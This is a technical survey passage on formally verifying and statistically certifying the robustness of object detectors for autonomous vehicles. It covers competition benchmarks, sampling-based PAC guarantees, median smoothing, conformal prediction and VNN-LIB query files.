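The memory estimate therefore applies to a straightforward implementation and is not an absolute limit. Computing time is a separate obstacle. By the formula in the second section, the work for fully connected layers grows with the cube of their width. The road image has about 151 times as many values as the benchmark image, so if layer width grew in proportion, the work would grow by a factor of about 3.4 million (151³). Convolutions reduce this factor considerably, but the problem remains large.

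More memory would not tighten the bounds either. A full-size detector has many more layers than the benchmark network, and each layer with unstable units adds approximation error. Interval bounds fit easily in memory, but in the runway experiments by Cohen and colleagues they could not prove the property for any box.

Better branch and bound can also save time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes an addition to alpha-beta-CROWN that removes the parts of a case already proved safe and tightens the ranges of hidden units. This addition cut total running time by more than half on a problem from control engineering, but it can only help if the verifier can first calculate bounds for the whole network.

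### Why the number of parameters misleads

The size of a neural network usually means its number of parameters. By this measure, verifiers can already handle networks larger than many detectors. VGG-16, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters and takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 queries of a benchmark based on VGG-16.

But these queries are easier than the parameter count suggests. Some allow only one pixel to change slightly, which probably makes few units unstable, while others allow all 150,528 colour values to change. Most proofs took less than half a minute, but three took about 18 minutes each, close to the average limit of 20.

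Most of VGG-16's parameters are also in a layer that is easy to bound. This fully connected layer connects 25,088 values to 4,096 units, which takes about 103 million parameters. Verifiers need to approximate only the activation functions, so the number of units matters more than the number of weights. A convolutional layer has few parameters because it applies the same weights everywhere in the image, but it can have millions of units. A first layer with 32 filters that halves the resolution of a 640 by 640 image has about 3.3 million.

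Other benchmarks in the same competition confirm that parameters are a poor guide:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Values that can vary | Best result by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 | all 32 queries solved |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | from one pixel to 150,528 values | all 18 queries proved |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 36 counterexamples and no proofs in 45 queries |

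The traffic-sign networks have about 1% of VGG-16's parameters, yet no tool proved any of the properties it was asked to check on them. This is largely because the networks were weak and most of the properties were false, but nine queries remained unresolved.

*Relusplitter*, a program by Li and Nguyen, offers a cleaner test because it gives a network more unstable units without changing the function it computes. On a benchmark that mixes original and rewritten networks, alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 queries. PyRAT solved 94, even though the rewritten networks had three times the usual time limit. Two networks that compute the same function can thus differ in how hard they are to verify.

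For a detector, the more informative numbers are how many input values can vary, how many units become unstable, and how many layers the bounds pass through. Apart from VGG-16 and the Collins network, no image benchmark in the 2026 competition has more than about 12,300 inputs, which is one hundredth of the number in the road image.

### What small vision transformers suggest about larger ones

Some detectors replace some or all of their convolutions with Transformer layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the image, which makes tight bounds difficult to compute (see the second section).

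The competition's vision-transformer benchmark contains two networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, one with two layers and the other with three. Both classify CIFAR-10 images of 32 by 32 pixels. The alpha-beta-CROWN team deliberately made the networks shallow and narrow. The team also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which uses fixed numbers after training. With these simplifications, the networks label 59.8% and 62.2% of unaltered images correctly, well short of practical accuracy.

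Each query allows changes of one brightness step and has a 100-second time limit. The team removed images for which an attack found a counterexample or simple linear bounds easily gave a proof. Of the remaining 200 queries, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 in about one second each, including dozens that no other tool could prove. This could be a breakthrough, but it needs independent confirmation. The competition penalised ACT for ten results on other benchmarks. Because this benchmark's creators removed most of the images with counterexamples, a tool that answered "safe" to every query would probably score just as well, and the creators warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound tools.

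A transformer-based detector would need far more attention computation than these networks. Attention compares each patch with every patch, including itself. The benchmark networks divide the image into 4 or 16 patches, which makes 16 or 256 pairs. A 640 by 640 image with patches of 16 by 16 pixels has 1,600 patches and 2.56 million pairs, for each attention head in each layer. Many transformer-based detectors don't need NMS, so the property to verify would be simpler. But the current results suggest that their networks will be harder to verify than convolutional ones for images of the same size.

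### Training a network so that it can be verified

Engineers can change the network instead of improving the verifier. Gowal and colleagues did this by including interval bounds in the training objective, and many later certified training methods build on this idea.

For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used a recent version of this approach to train six image classifiers. He then ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each:

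| Dataset and ε | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

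Training for provable robustness lowers accuracy considerably. Networks trained only for accuracy commonly label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the network with proofs for changes of up to 8/255 labels 57% correctly. Progress at this perturbation size has been slow. Gowal and colleagues proved robustness for 32.0% of the images in 2018, compared with 35.5% here.

Certified training doesn't remove the need for long computations, either. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out after 1,000 seconds each, which adds up to almost 35 days of computing.

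The two CIFAR-10 networks for 2/255 show how verifier timeouts can distort a comparison of robustness. For each network, about 11% of the images were classified correctly but had a counterexample that the verifier found. We get this figure by subtracting the proofs and timeouts from the correct answers. The wide network is more accurate but has fewer proofs, because the verifier timed out on more of its images. It may therefore be as robust as the standard network, or more so. An engineer who chose the network with more proofs would give up accuracy, possibly for no gain in robustness.

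The competition benchmark contains 60 of these queries, chosen to include 36 on which alpha-beta-CROWN had taken more than 100 seconds or timed out. With a shorter time limit, averaging six minutes, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 and Vibecheck solved 33. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples but proved nothing, so linear bounds alone were not enough even for networks trained to be verifiable.

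All six networks are classifiers. For a road detector, lower accuracy means missing more pedestrians in unaltered images. A manufacturer would have to show that protection against small pixel changes is worth the extra misses, and for most roads it probably isn't. The YOLO benchmark uses adversarial training, a milder approach that trains the network on altered images but includes no bounds in the objective.

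### Verifying a smaller network or only the last layers

Shrinking the backbone, as in the YOLO benchmark, reduces the number of units and layers. A proof about the small network does not apply to the large one, so it is useful only if the car runs the small detector, perhaps as a backup to a more accurate one.

Another option is to leave the detector unchanged and verify only its last layers, as Cheng and colleagues did with the Audi network. In a detector, these layers are still large because they preserve the layout of the image. If the last hidden layer has a grid of 20 by 20 cells with 512 values per cell, it contains 204,800 values, which is more than VGG-16 takes as input.

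A verifier could examine one cell at a time, which would leave only 512 inputs in the simplest designs. But to establish local robustness at a given road image, the proof must cover every combination of these 512 values that can occur in the perturbation set. Guaranteed ranges for the values require bounds through all the earlier layers, which the shortcut was meant to avoid. Cheng and colleagues avoided this calculation by recording ranges from training images, but those ranges do not guarantee that the values will stay inside them when the image changes slightly. A proof based on them therefore still depends on the monitor in the car.

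## What can be guaranteed for a full-size detector by sampling?

Exact verifiers run out of memory well before they reach images of 640 by 640 pixels, but a full-size detector can process such an image in a fraction of a second. Sampling methods only need to run the detector on randomly altered images and draw conclusions from the outputs, so they work with any number of layers and any type of activation function. Unlike exact verifiers, they don't show that a property holds for every image in the perturbation set.

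Liu and colleagues apply this idea to unmodified YOLO detectors, including NMS. Their result is a PAC guarantee (short for "probably approximately correct"):

with confidence of at least 1 − β, P(the detector finds the object in x) ≥ 1 − α

Here x is a random image from the perturbation set, and "finds" again means that the final list contains a box with the right class and an IoU of at least τ. The detector may miss the object on at most a share α of the altered images. Because a sample can be unlucky, the procedure may wrongly accept an object that the detector misses more often than this, but over many repeated runs it would do so in at most a share β of them.

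### Estimating the range of the outputs

The first step finds a range for every number that the network outputs:

1. Draw 30,000 random images from the perturbation set and run the network on each. For every output j, record v_j, the largest deviation from its value on the original image.
2. Draw 5,000 new images. For each image and output, divide the deviation by v_j.
3. Let c be the largest of all these ratios. The estimated range of output j is its original value plus or minus c · v_j.

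Suppose a network has two outputs, with v₁ = 2 and v₂ = 0.1. If the largest deviations among the new images are 1.9 and 0.12, the ratios are 0.95 and 1.2. Then c is 1.2, and the ranges extend 2.4 and 0.12 to either side.

The first 30,000 images only determine the proportions of the range. The guarantee comes from the second group, which has to determine just one number, c. The required sample size therefore doesn't depend on how many outputs the network has, which matters for a detector with 25,200 candidate boxes. Liu and colleagues use this formula:

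N ≥ 2 ln(1/β)/α + 2 + 2 ln(2/α)/α

For α = β = 0.0099, the three terms are about 932, 2 and 1,072, so N must be at least 2,007, and the 5,000 images are more than enough.

Even 2,007 images are more than needed, because the formula comes from a general theorem about estimating several numbers at once. A direct argument is enough for a single number. Suppose more than a share α of all altered images had a ratio above c. Then none of the N sampled images came from that share, which happens with a probability of at most (1 − α)ᴺ. For α = 0.0099, this probability drops below 0.0099 at N = 464. By the same calculation, 5,000 images are enough to show that the range covers about 99.9% of the altered images, rather than 99%.

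### Proving that NMS keeps a good box

The second step is an actual proof, but only about the estimated range. It has to show that the final list contains a good box for every combination of outputs in that range. Liu and colleagues do this by looking for safe boxes. A box is safe if it meets two conditions throughout the range:

1. It has the right class, a confidence of at least 0.25 and an IoU of at least τ with the true box.
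2. No bad box can displace it. A bad box has the same class but an IoU below τ with the true box. It can displace the first box if it is at least as confident and the two have an IoU of 0.45 or more with each other.

One safe box is enough to ensure that the detector finds the object. If that box is in the final list, the detector has found the object. If it is missing, the list contains the box that displaced it. By the second condition, the displacing box cannot be bad, so the detector has still found the object.

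In the road example from the first section, candidate A (confidence 0.80) finds the car, candidate B (0.78) does not, and NMS keeps only the more confident one. Suppose the boxes stay where they are and both confidences can change by 0.005. A is always more confident than B, so A is safe at τ = 0.5. If the confidences can change by 0.02, the range includes the case where they are swapped, so A is no longer safe. This case is included even if the two confidences always rise and fall together, because each output can vary independently within the range.

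Liu and colleagues search for such combinations with Gurobi, a commercial solver. The problem is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program in which the box areas are the quadratic terms. To avoid the division in the IoU, they pick a value t and have the solver test whether the overlap minus t times the union can become negative. Each test halves the interval that must contain the lowest IoU, and seventeen halvings determine it to within 0.00001. Before this search, they discard the many boxes that can never reach the required class or confidence. The check takes 4.9 seconds per object on average.

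This step can fail to prove a true property, because it requires one particular box to be good throughout the range.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix also doesn't match the definition. It separates boxes that certainly have the right class from boxes that might have it, and checks only whether a box of the second kind can displace one of the first. In the road example, A and B are both certainly cars, so the pseudocode would never compare them and would accept A in both cases. If the software does the same, this step isn't sound even for the estimated range.

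### Testing a suspected failure

If there is no safe box, the solver returns a combination of outputs that might lead to a misdetection. The network may never produce this combination, so the third step estimates its distance from the nearest output that the network does produce. If the distance is at most 0.01, the verdict is "unsafe". Otherwise, the program removes from the range everything within that distance of the combination and repeats the NMS check on the rest.

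The smallest distance in a sample would be too optimistic an estimate, since an image outside the sample may come closer. Liu and colleagues use a lower value:

d = max(0, (B − C(A − B))/(1 + 2C))

A and B are the largest and smallest distances between the suspected failure and the outputs for 2,000 random images. C measures how misleading the smallest distance in a sample can be. For each of 3,000 sampled outputs, the program measures the distances to ten others and divides the smallest by the difference between the largest and the smallest. C is the highest of these ratios. If A = 8, B = 6 and C = 1, then d is about 1.3 instead of 6. If C = 3, d is zero and the program can't remove anything.

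An "unsafe" verdict is weaker evidence of a failure here than it is for alpha-beta-CROWN, because the method doesn't produce an image on which the detector fails. It also returns "unsafe" when the distance estimate is zero or when it uses up the permitted number of rounds. In other verifiers' terms, many of these verdicts would be "unknown".

### How 37,000 images give 98% at 98% confidence

Two things can go wrong for a random image. Its output may lie outside the estimated range, or it may lie in the part that the third step removed. Each has a probability of at most 0.0099, so the detector finds the object with a probability of at least

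1 − 2 × 0.0099 = 0.9802

Each of these two limits also has its own chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample. The third step adds a small term for the case that its 2,000 images give misleading distances, so the confidence is at least

1 − 2 × 0.0099 − 2 × 0.995²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9801

Calculating C needs 33,000 outputs, but the program can reuse those from the first step, so the total is 30,000 + 5,000 + 2,000 = 37,000 images per object. Each additional round of removal would lower both the probability and the confidence by about one percentage point. Liu and colleagues found that the first round brings most of the benefit and used only one.

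### Results on YOLOv3, v5, v8 and 11

The main experiment used 100 random photographs, containing 527 labelled objects, from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes. The average time was 43 to 147 seconds, apparently per image, on a server with eight GPUs. To check the verdicts, Liu and colleagues then randomly altered each image a million times and recorded whether the detector ever missed the object.

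The table shows the results for τ = 0.5. "Accepted, robust" is the method's acceptance rate for objects the detector never missed, and "Accepted, not robust" is its acceptance rate for objects the detector missed at least once. The letters m and x mark the medium and large versions of a model.

| Model | Accepted, robust (ε = 1/255) | Accepted, not robust (ε = 1/255) | Accepted, robust (ε = 2/255) | Accepted, not robust (ε = 2/255) |
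|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 95.7% | 1.3% | 85.8% | 0.0% |
| YOLOv3-SPP | 95.6% | 0.0% | 87.4% | 0.0% |
| YOLOv5m | 96.0% | 2.9% | 92.4% | 0.5% |
| YOLOv5x | 94.8% | 0.7% | 90.6% | 0.6% |
| YOLOv8m | 97.3% | 2.6% | 93.9% | 2.4% |
| YOLOv8x | 95.1% | 0.0% | 89.7% | 0.6% |
| YOLO11m | 95.0% | 3.0% | 93.1% | 1.1% |
| YOLO11x | 94.9% | 2.9% | 85.2% | 1.4% |

No exact verifier can handle a detector anywhere near this size. The estimated ranges are also narrow enough to be useful, because the method accepts most of the objects it should.

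With YOLO11x, 137 of the 527 objects were not robust at an ε of 1/255. Doubling the noise added only 11 more, so the detector probably missed most of the 137 in the unaltered photographs too.

The guarantee allows a failure in one image out of 50, so the wrongly accepted objects, about four for YOLO11x at the lower noise level, don't contradict it. A million trials can reveal a failure that occurs in only one image out of 100,000. Brückner and colleagues, who develop a competing method, criticise the certificates as unsound "even for small models". This is correct for the sampled version, and Liu and colleagues state that PAC methods give no deterministic guarantee. For small networks, Liu and colleagues also describe a third step that uses linear bounds instead of samples, and they call that version sound. It is unclear whether the criticism also applies to that version.

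Liu and colleagues also tested YOLO11x on 40 images from their own autonomous vehicles. The test took about 32 seconds on average, and every accepted object survived the random trials. But the noise was only one third or two thirds of a brightness step, and a change of one third disappears when software rounds the image to ordinary pixel values. The test therefore shows that the method runs on road images, but not that the detector tolerates camera noise.

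With a different condition in the second step, the method can also check for detections of objects that aren't there. On ten photographs, it accepted 86% to 92% of the robust cases under three types of noise and never accepted a case wrongly.

### Would a simple random test do as well?

The guarantee concerns whether the detector finds the object in each altered image. A much simpler way to obtain it is to run the complete detector, including NMS, on randomly altered images and count the misses. If the detector missed the object in more than 2% of altered images, it would pass 194 independent trials with a probability of less than 0.98¹⁹⁴, which is just under 2%. A test of 194 images with no misses therefore gives the same guarantee of at least a 98% probability of detection, at 98% confidence. With 37,000 images and no misses, the failure rate is below about 1 in 9,500 at the same confidence.

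Liu and colleagues compare their method with one that would need more than 11 million images for the same guarantee, because it estimates 25,200 limits, one for each candidate box. But the property depends on only one number per image, the best IoU of any box with the right class in the final list. For a single number, the formula in their appendix requires 854 images at 98% and 98%.

The million random trials used to check the method are a simple test of this kind, and they provide stronger evidence than the certificate. If an object passes all of them, its failure rate is below 4 in a million at the same confidence.

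If a camera takes 30 images per second and the noise in each one is independent, a detector that misses a pedestrian in 2% of the images does so about once every 1.7 seconds. Single misses may be harmless if other software tracks the pedestrian from image to image, but a manufacturer would still want a much stricter limit. The number of images needed per object is inversely proportional to the limit, so a limit of one in a million requires about 3.9 million images.

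The NMS step may turn out to be the more useful part of the method because it can use ranges from any source. If bound propagation supplied guaranteed ranges for a smaller detector, a correct implementation of the step would extend the proof to the final list of detections, including for images with several objects, which the exact methods in the third section don't cover.

### Random noise is a weak opponent

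Neither the range method nor the simple test gives much information about the worst image in the perturbation set. The effects of random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out, while an attack can choose changes that all push the detector's output in the same direction.

A simplified calculation shows why random sampling is unlikely to find an attack. Suppose the confidence of a box depends on the 18,000 colour values in a car's 100 × 60 pixels. Increasing any one value by ε changes the confidence by one unit, up for some values and down for others, and these effects add together. An attack that changes every value by ε in the harmful direction therefore changes the confidence by 18,000 units. With uniform random noise between −ε and ε, the total effect has a standard deviation of √(18,000/3), or about 77 units. The attack is about 232 standard deviations from the average, so no realistic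 number of random images would include one with a similar effect.

The experiments show the same effect. Liu and colleagues also attacked the detectors with projected gradient descent (PGD), the kind of attack that alpha-beta-CROWN runs first. They compared the lowest IoU their method certified for each object with the IoU after the attack. The average difference was 0.42 to 0.53 at τ = 0.5, and 0.39 to 0.46 at τ = 0.7.

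These differences are absolute, so their direction has to be inferred. An object that passes at τ = 0.7 has a certified IoU of at least 0.7, so the IoU after an attack can be at most 0.3 higher. An average difference of about 0.4 is therefore plausible only if the attack results are mostly below the certified bounds. The baseline, which takes the worst IoU from a million random images, supports this reading. It is less cautious than a bound over the whole estimated range, and it lies even further from the attack results.

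Twenty steps of PGD, a standard attack, typically found images on which the detector did far worse than the supposed lower bound. A sound verifier would make this impossible, but this bound holds only for nearly all random images, and the attacked image isn't random. Liu and colleagues describe their bounds as tighter than the baseline's because they are closer to the PGD results. Since both sets of bounds are above those results, neither is valid for attacks, and "more cautious" would be a better description than "tighter".

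Liu and colleagues defend the focus on noise by arguing that robustness to common disturbances such as sensor noise is acceptable for practical use, and that requiring complete robustness often makes a network much less accurate. This is reasonable if nobody is trying to deceive the car, but the test noise then has to resemble the actual camera's noise. The method works with any distribution from which software can draw independent samples, so an engineer could replace the uniform noise with a noise model measured from the camera.

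### Median smoothing

Sampling can also protect against deliberate attacks if the manufacturer is willing to change the detector. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, build a new detector around an existing one:

1. Make 2,000 copies of the image and add strong random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 0.25, or about 64 brightness steps.
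2. Remove most of the noise with a denoising network and run the original detector on each copy.
3. Sort the boxes in each list by label and location, so that the same position in every list refers to the same object as often as possible.
4. Return the median of each box coordinate over the 2,000 lists.

An attack can shift the whole cloud of noisy copies, but only by a small distance compared with its width. Most of the noisy copies of the attacked image could therefore also have come from the original. This limits how far the median can move. If the size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, is less than r, the new median lies between two percentiles of the original results:

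Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Chiang and colleagues use r = 0.36, so r/σ = 1.44 and the two percentiles are 7.5% and 92.5%. Suppose the left edge of a car is at pixel 100 in the median, at 96 in the 7.5th percentile and at 105 in the 92.5th. No attack of this size can then move the edge that the smoothed detector reports below 96 or above 105. The actual calculation uses slightly wider limits, because 2,000 copies only give estimates of the percentiles. With a range for each edge, the worst IoU follows from checking 16 boxes, as in the method of Cohen and colleagues.

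The median works better than the mean because a few extreme results hardly affect it. Any bound on how far the mean can move must allow for a box anywhere in the image, which makes the bound very wide.

This guarantee covers every attack within the size limit, but the limit is small. A change of size 0.36, spread evenly over the 1.2 million values of the road image, changes each value by about a twelfth of a brightness step. The perturbation sets of Liu and colleagues allow changes of one or two full steps per value.

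The loss of accuracy is severe. On 5,000 COCO images, average precision, a standard measure that combines missed objects and false detections, fell from 48.7% for the original YOLOv3 to 31.9% for the smoothed version. The guaranteed value under attack was 4.2%. Chiang and colleagues ran an attack that reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1%, and concluded that the guarantee is probably much too pessimistic. But the attack estimated its gradients from only five noisy copies, so it may have been too weak.

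Less noise would preserve more accuracy but require far more copies. Liu and colleagues calculate that certifying a change of size 2/255 with a σ of 1/765 would take about 3.9 billion copies. Here r/σ = 6, which puts the lower percentile at about one in a billion, so a smaller sample would probably contain no result that low.

The sampling is needed in the car as well as during development, because the guarantee applies only to the smoothed detector. The car would have to process every camera image 2,000 times, which at 30 images per second means 60,000 runs per second.

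### Conformal prediction: errors over many road scenes

All the guarantees so far concern altered versions of one image. Conformal prediction instead limits the average error on new images, without analysing the network or adding noise. It measures errors on labelled images not used in training, and makes the output more conservative until the errors are rare enough.

Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, adjust three things after NMS: the confidence threshold for keeping a box, a margin that enlarges each box, and the number of labels reported for each object. A box could then come with the labels "car or van" instead of only "car". For a single setting λ, such as the margin, the standard procedure chooses the smallest λ for which

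(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

Lᵢ(λ) is the error on labelled image i, and B is the largest possible error on one image. Adding B covers the worst case for the next, unknown image. A larger λ must never increase the error.

Suppose the error is the share of objects in an image that stick out of their enlarged boxes, so B = 1. With 999 labelled images and α = 0.05, the errors may add up to at most 49. If they add up to 80 with a margin of 4 pixels, 52 with 8 pixels and 47 with 9 pixels, the procedure selects a margin of 9 pixels. On average, at most 5% of the objects in a new image will then stick out of their boxes. This addresses the condition from the third section that a box should contain the whole pedestrian.

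A detector needs several settings that depend on each other, because the confidence threshold determines which boxes exist. Andéol and colleagues therefore extend the procedure to choose the threshold first and then the other settings, using the same labelled images for both steps.

The labelled images and the new images must be independent and come from the same distribution. Road data easily violates this. A thousand consecutive frames from one drive show nearly the same scene, so they provide much less evidence than a thousand independent images. If all the labelled images come from summer, the guarantee doesn't cover snow.

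Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average error. If 90% of the images show daylight with an error of 1%, and 10% show night with an error of 41%, the average is 5%. An engineer can calibrate separately for night images, but has to know in advance which conditions matter and collect enough labelled images for each. The error limit can't be smaller than B/(n + 1), so a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 images per condition.

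### Comparing the guarantees

| Guarantee | What it covers | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof by a sound verifier | Every image in a perturbation set around one image | The verifier works correctly, and the verified network matches the one in the car | Seconds to hours per query, and only for small detectors |
| Range method of Liu and colleagues | At least 98% of the random changes to one image, with 98% confidence | The samples are independent and the noise resembles the real disturbance | 37,000 runs per object, about one to two minutes |
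| Simple random test | The same | The same | 194 runs if the detector never misses the object |
| Median smoothing | Every change to one image below a size limit, with 99.999% confidence for each coordinate limit | The car runs the smoothed detector | 2,000 runs per camera image in the car, and a large loss of accuracy |
| Conformal prediction | The average error on new images | Labelled and new images are independent and come from the same distribution | Labelled images for calibration, larger boxes and less specific labels |

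## What tools and file formats does an automated pipeline need?

For each query, a verifier needs one file with the network and another with the property. Most verifiers now accept the same two formats, so a script can prepare a query once and send it to several tools. ONNX, the network format, stores a graph of operations, such as convolutions and additions, and their weights. VNN-LIB, the property format, is plain text. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), more than a dozen verifiers support this kind of pipeline.

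A few years earlier, engineers often had to translate each problem by hand. In *DNNV*, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021) compared 13 verifiers and found little overlap between their input formats. Two of the verifiers, Reluplex and Neurify, had the properties hard-coded. Their DNNV tool takes an ONNX network and a property, rewrites both for a chosen verifier, runs it and translates the answer. This raised the verifiers' support for existing benchmarks from 30% to 74%.

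### Preparing the network

Suppose an engineer wants to verify a small road detector like the one in the YOLO benchmark, with images of 52 by 52 pixels and 845 candidate boxes. The property is that at least one box still finds a particular car, whatever happens within the perturbation set. The engineer's script first has to turn the trained detector into a network that a verifier can read:

1. **Export.** Frameworks such as PyTorch support ONNX, and converters exist for others, including TensorFlow. The script fixes the input size and runs some images through both versions to compare the boxes.
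2. **Cut.** If the exported file includes NMS, the script removes it and keeps the raw candidate boxes. NMS returns a list whose length depends on the image, and some verifiers can't process outputs of variable size. Ladner and colleagues report this limitation for Agate, a new verifier in the 2026 competition.
3. **Rewrite.** The script replaces operations that the verifier doesn't support with equivalent ones.
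4. **Append the property.** Extra layers turn the 845 boxes into a single number that is positive only if the detector finds the car.

The third step often involves batch normalisation, which rescales the output of a layer. Suppose a convolution calculates 2p + 1 from a pixel value p. Batch normalisation then subtracts 3, divides by 4, multiplies by 2 and adds 5. The result is p + 4, so one convolution with different weights can replace both operations. DNNV does this automatically, along with six other simplifications. If an operation has no equivalent among the supported ones, someone has to extend the verifier or redesign the network.

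In the fourth step, the script calculates three numbers for each box j. The position score p_j is A_I − τ·A_U, as in the third section. The confidence score c_j is the box's confidence minus 0.25, and the label score k_j is the class score for "car" minus the highest other class score. The network then outputs

h(x) = the largest value of min(p_j, c_j, k_j) over all boxes j

The minimum is positive only if the box passes all three tests, and the largest value is positive only if at least one box does.

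The script could leave these tests to the property file, since VNN-LIB has "and" and "or", but the competition requires conditions to be written as a list of alternatives, each a set of comparisons joined by "and". A failure here means that every box fails at least one of its three tests. Listing every way this can happen would take 3⁸⁴⁵ alternatives, a number with 404 digits. Minimum and maximum layers avoid the need for this list.

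They also add units that the verifier has to bound. The script can reduce their number by including only, say, the ten boxes closest to the car. The proof stays sound, because if at least one of these ten always detects the car, at least one of the 845 does too. However, the verifier may fail to prove a true property if the only box that detects the car is sometimes outside the ten.

### A query, line by line

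The property file for one car and one perturbation set could look like this, after a first line that states the version of VNN-LIB:

```
(declare-network detector
  (declare-input X real [1,3,52,52])
  (declare-output H real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0,0,0,0] 0.494))
(assert (<= X[0,0,0,0] 0.502))
; two such lines for each of the other 8,111 colour values
(assert (<= H[0] 0.0))
```

The first line introduces a network and gives it a name. The file does not contain the network itself, so the script has to specify which ONNX file the verifier should use for that name.

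The second line declares the input X, one image with three colour channels, 52 rows and 52 columns. The word "real" lets the verifier calculate with exact real numbers, although a computer rounds its results. The third line declares the output H, the single number h(x) from the added layers.

The next two lines limit the first colour value of the first pixel. Counting starts at zero, so all its indices are 0. The value in the original image is 0.498, and ε is 0.004, or about one brightness step. The line that starts with a semicolon is a comment that stands in for the remaining limits.

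The last line asserts that the detector *fails* because a VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. The verifier searches for an input that satisfies all the assertions at once. If it finds one, the answer is "sat" and the verdict is "unsafe". If no such input exists, the query is unsatisfiable ("unsat") and the verdict is "safe".

This convention makes it easy to write a query backwards. With >= instead of <= in the last line, the verifier would search for an image on which the detector succeeds. It would report "sat" for a good detector and "unsat" for one that misses the car in every image of the set, so the pipeline would record the failing detector as safe. If a pixel's lower and upper limits were swapped, no image could satisfy the assertions, and the verdict would be "safe" for any network.

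Both files would follow the rules of the format, so a parser would accept them. A script can catch these mistakes by testing the original image before it starts the verifier. The image should satisfy all the input limits and give a positive h(x). If h(x) isn't positive, either the query is wrong or the detector already misses the car. A query with a known answer is also a useful test. For example, if the script moves the true box to an empty part of the road, the verdict should be "unsafe".

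### Generating and running the queries

The script repeats this for every object and perturbation set. A hundred images with three objects each and five values of ε produce 1,500 property files. The script may not need to run all of them, because the perturbation sets for each object are nested. A proof for one ε also covers all smaller values, and a counterexample refutes the property for all larger ones. A binary search over ε therefore needs at most three runs per object instead of five, provided that every run ends in a proof or a counterexample.

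The files get large for realistic images. A 640 by 640 image has 1,228,800 colour values, so it needs about 2.5 million lines of limits, which take up more than 75 megabytes. The script can avoid this when the change has only a few parameters. For a change in brightness, it can store the image in the network and include a layer that adds the same amount to every pixel. That amount is then the only input, and limiting it takes two lines.

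The property file can also specify the true box, instead of the network. Storing the box as fixed numbers in the added layers requires a separate ONNX file for each of the 300 objects. One ONNX file is enough if those layers take the box as a second input and each property file sets its four coordinates, but the verifier must then support multiple inputs.

Running the queries is the easiest part to automate. In the competition, each tool has a script that takes the network, the property and a time limit. Some tools can also run a list of queries. NeVer2's *Command-line interface* describes one command for a single query and another for a table of queries, with an option for the time limit and a results file. The pipeline then collects the verdict, running time and any counterexample for each query.

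For small detectors, starting the verifier can take longer than the proof. Ladner and colleagues measured a start-up time of 5.6 seconds for alpha-beta-CROWN. Starting it separately for each of 1,500 queries would take 2.3 hours in total, while the proofs would take 50 minutes if each took two seconds. The competition's organisers list a mode for processing queries in batches among their ideas for future years.

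### What VNN-LIB 1.0 lacked

The query above uses version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, which came out in 2026. Version 1.0 put all the inputs in one flat list, with names beginning with X, and all the outputs in another, with names beginning with Y. The script had to calculate that the sixth value in the first row of the second colour was number 2,709 in the list. If the network stored the colours in a different order than the script assumed, the limits would apply to the wrong pixels.

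*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) identifies four more serious problems. Version 1.0 had no exact grammar, so different verifiers accepted incompatible variants. It allowed only one network with one input and one output. It couldn't specify whether a verifier should use exact or rounded numbers. It also didn't formally define what a query means, so nobody could prove that a verifier interprets queries correctly.

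Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB has a fixed grammar, and every input and output has a declared type and shape. The VNN-LIB team supplies parsers, so developers don't need to write their own. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* claims that these parsers are 2 to 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers, which matters for property files with millions of lines.

A query can now include several networks. This suits the stop-sign property from the fourth section, which involves a driving network and a specification network. The query declares both and requires their inputs to be equal. The verifier then searches for an image on which the specification network outputs "yes" and the driving network doesn't output "decelerate". Previously, engineers had to merge the two networks into one ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is not the one that runs in practice,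 and that merging prevents verifiers from sharing bounds between copies of the same network.

The two networks can also be versions of the same detector, before and after retraining or compression. The query can specify that they have the same structure but different weights, which lets the verifier reuse information from one for the other. Both ONNX files currently have to use the same version of ONNX's operator set, or the verifier should report an error. A carmaker comparing a new detector with last year's may therefore have to export the old one again.

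Version 2.0 can also refer to values inside a network. This would help with properties like those that Cheng and colleagues tested on the Audi network, where a second network reads one of the last layers. However, the query must use the layer's name in the ONNX file, which may change when the network is exported again. Input and output names don't have this problem, because the verifier matches them by order.

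The new format also standardises how other programs start a verifier and check which features it supports. Some tools for writing properties don't yet support all of the format's features. For example, the specification language Vehicle accepts only networks with one input and one output, according to its documentation.

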